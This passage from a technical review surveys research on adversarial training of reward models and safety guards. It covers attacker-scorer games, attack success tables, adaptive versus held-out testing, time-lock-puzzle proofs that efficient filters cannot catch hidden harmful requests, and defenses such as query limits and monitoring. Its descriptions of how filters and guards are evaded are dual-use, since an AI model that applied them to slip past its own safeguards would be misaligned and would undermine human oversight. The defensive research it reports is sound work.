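How the researchers retrained the model mattered much more. On one dataset, training from scratch on the combined data gave the 67.0% accuracy, but fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new examples alone reduced it to 51.5%, close to guessing. A developer who fine-tunes a scorer only on its latest failures could therefore erase much of what it had learned.

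For the robustness test, a separate language model made responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled words or put them in capitals. The retrained models resisted these changes better on average, but did slightly worse on capital letters. The test changed responses by a different method from the one used in training, but nobody optimized the changes against the retrained models. The paper does not claim that the models are robust in general.

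### A game between two models

A fixed set of errors becomes less useful for training as the scorer learns to detect them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) therefore alternate between training the attacker and training the scorer. One language model tries to introduce an error into a correct step of a mathematical solution, and a process reward model judges whether the resulting step is correct.

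| Result | Reward for the corrupting model | Reward for the process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, rejected | 0 | +1 |
| Step still correct, accepted | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, rejected | −1 | −1 |

The penalty for leaving a step correct keeps the corrupting model from making harmless changes and relying on false blocks. A program checks whether the step is still correct by comparing its numbers, nouns and operations with those in the original solution. This needs no human labels, but it could mislabel a valid step that is written very differently.

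Half the process reward model's training steps are correct. The other half contain errors from current and earlier versions of the corrupting model, so that the scorer can still detect old mistakes. In one problem about dice, the errors progressed from simple miscounts to giving equal weight to probabilities that needed different weights.

Juneja and colleagues used the trained scorer to guide four language models, sampling up to five candidates per step. The paper's text reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best process reward model trained by other methods, but the individual results in its main comparison average only 2.3 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but fell by about 0.9 points on MATH500, the test most similar to the training data.

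The scorer still misses errors that the corrupting model rarely produces, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. Enlarging the corrupting model from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the scorer. The range of errors the corrupting model produces therefore seems to limit this method more than the scorer's capacity to learn them. However, the experiments measure how well the scorer guides ordinary problem solving and don't include an attacker who searches for errors it still misses.

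### Training on one attack and testing with another

Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their retrained models against standard text-editing attacks. Tamber's group made this kind of comparison with reward models of 3 billion parameters. Their training examples need no judge, because damaging words in a response or inserting an unrelated sentence should not raise its score. During training, they penalized any increase.

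The table shows how often three attacks made a reward model prefer a worse response after each kind of training. The combined training used random edits, token swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to each token's embedding. Accuracy is the average over two public sets of ordinary comparisons.

| Training examples | Random edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Word swaps proposed by a language model | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
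|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered text | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 62.9% |

Training the reward models on one kind of edit gave them some protection against other kinds, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But no training protected them much against word swaps, which produce more natural text. Training on paraphrases, which made guard models' verdicts more stable, gave the reward models almost no protection against deliberate edits.

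Combined training also slowed the attacks, so success rates alone understate its benefit. The average number of rounds rose from 98 to 276 for random edits and from 49 to 83 for word swaps. At 256 candidates per round, the word-swap attack used about 21,000 scores per response, up from about 12,000. These averages count a failed attack as 512 rounds, the maximum allowed.

### Held-out tests and adaptive tests

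A retrained scorer can do well on a held-out test, which uses attacks it didn't encounter in training, but badly on an adaptive test, which searches for new attacks against the retrained scorer. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, reports that retraining one guard cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 75% to about 1%, but a search using the guard's score still beat it on 47 of 50 items.

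These figures are compatible because a held-out test measures the average success of attacks chosen in advance, while an adaptive search needs only one success among many candidates. As with best-of-N, even a 1% chance per candidate makes a success likely within a few hundred tries. A search that learns from the scores would normally need fewer.

Held-out tests are still useful for comparing training methods, because every scorer faces the same attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) trained one guard against a changing set of attacks and another against a fixed set. The success rate of attack families excluded from training fell from 54% to 26% as the first guard trained, compared with 49% for the second. This is good evidence that variety in training helps a guard generalize, but much weaker evidence about how the guard would perform against someone who studied it.

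An adaptive test has the opposite limitation. It can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none, because its result depends on the skill and budget of whoever runs it. For example, Li and colleagues' search rarely fooled the judge retrained on opening sentences, but a search designed for that judge might do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

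### What an efficient filter cannot catch

Even unlimited adversarial training might not produce a filter that catches everything. The impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues, described earlier, hides harmful requests in time-lock puzzles that a generator can open but a much faster filter cannot. Each puzzle asks for the value of:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret primes, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known practical method is to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent first. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion squarings.

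The proof uses the answer to a puzzle to encrypt a harmful request, then hides the result in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. A filter that runs too quickly to solve the puzzle can't block such prompts without also blocking ordinary ones.

The theorem requires many possible innocent prompts, because if a service accepted only a short list of requests, its filter could check each prompt against the list. The theorem also assumes that nobody has a shortcut for solving the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions. In those results, "efficient" means that the filter's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

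| What the filter checks | Filters covered | Cryptographic assumption | What else the proof requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the generator | Time-lock puzzles exist | The generator opens hidden puzzles |
| Prompts | Any efficient filter | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | The generator and the attacker share a secret key |
| Prompts | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption exists | The generator holds the private key to a published public key |
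| Prompts and responses | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the generator | Time-lock puzzles exist | No efficient filter can compute the standard of harm |

The requirements in the last column limit how far the results apply to real systems. An ordinary language model doesn't share a secret key with attackers, for instance. Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had seemed theoretical. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the gap in computing power between filters and generators also creates weaknesses in unmodified, deployed systems.

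The result for responses applies where harm is not apparent from the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that if the standard of harm were computable, the computation would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore has little bearing on text that a competent reader could recognize as dangerous, which is what most guard models screen for.

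Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in practice. As they gave several kinds of filter more queries, the rate of harmful output fell but leveled off above zero. The evidence is weak because they identified harm by keywords, so safe text that mentions a dangerous subject could keep the measured rate above zero even with a perfect filter. Some of their filters also worked by choosing the least risky of several responses, which cannot help when all candidates are harmful.

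These results are a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but they don't show how often a particular filter will fail or how much work an attacker would need to make it fail.

### Raising the attacker's costs

An imperfect defense can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks too slow or expensive for most people. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time expert testers needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The testers still succeeded against every system, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the required time is rising only for certain models and categories of request. The figures cover all of a model's safeguards, so they don't show how much of the increase came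 from better scorers.

Making attacks harder to develop deters fewer people once someone publishes one that works. The protection then lasts only if the developer fixes the weakness quickly, or if attackers have to rebuild the attack for each request.

**Hiding the scores** deprives an attacker of the feedback that guides a search. Most users don't need the scores, so they lose little. But each label still reveals a little information, and an attacker may be able to infer the scores from the system's outputs.

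**Query limits** and adversarial training make each other more effective. If a service allowed 1,000 scored candidates per account per day, the word-swap attack would take about 12 days against the original reward model and 21 days against the retrained one, at the rates Tamber and colleagues measured. An attacker with 21 accounts could still finish in a day, so the limit's strength depends on how well the service controls who can open accounts.

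A query limit also changes which test results matter. Tamber and colleagues warn that a small search budget can make a scorer seem more robust than it is. That is true for a public scorer, which attackers can query as often as they like. For a private scorer, attack success under a small budget may be the more realistic measure, provided that the service can enforce the limit.

**Monitoring** lets a service penalize failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the guard flags every failure, and the service closes an account after five flags. An attacker then has about a 5% chance of success per account, and needs about 20 accounts for one success. If each of an honest user's exchanges has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, that user has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of reaching five flags in 1,000 exchanges.

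In practice, false flags are not independent. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day could reach five flags quickly, so a service might review such accounts before closing them. Neither a query limit nor a count of flags would reveal an attacker who tests thousands of candidates on a similar public model and submits only the best one.

These restrictions supplement training but can't replace it, because a leak of the scorer's weights would remove them all. They also don't apply to a scorer with public weights. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that models with public weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.
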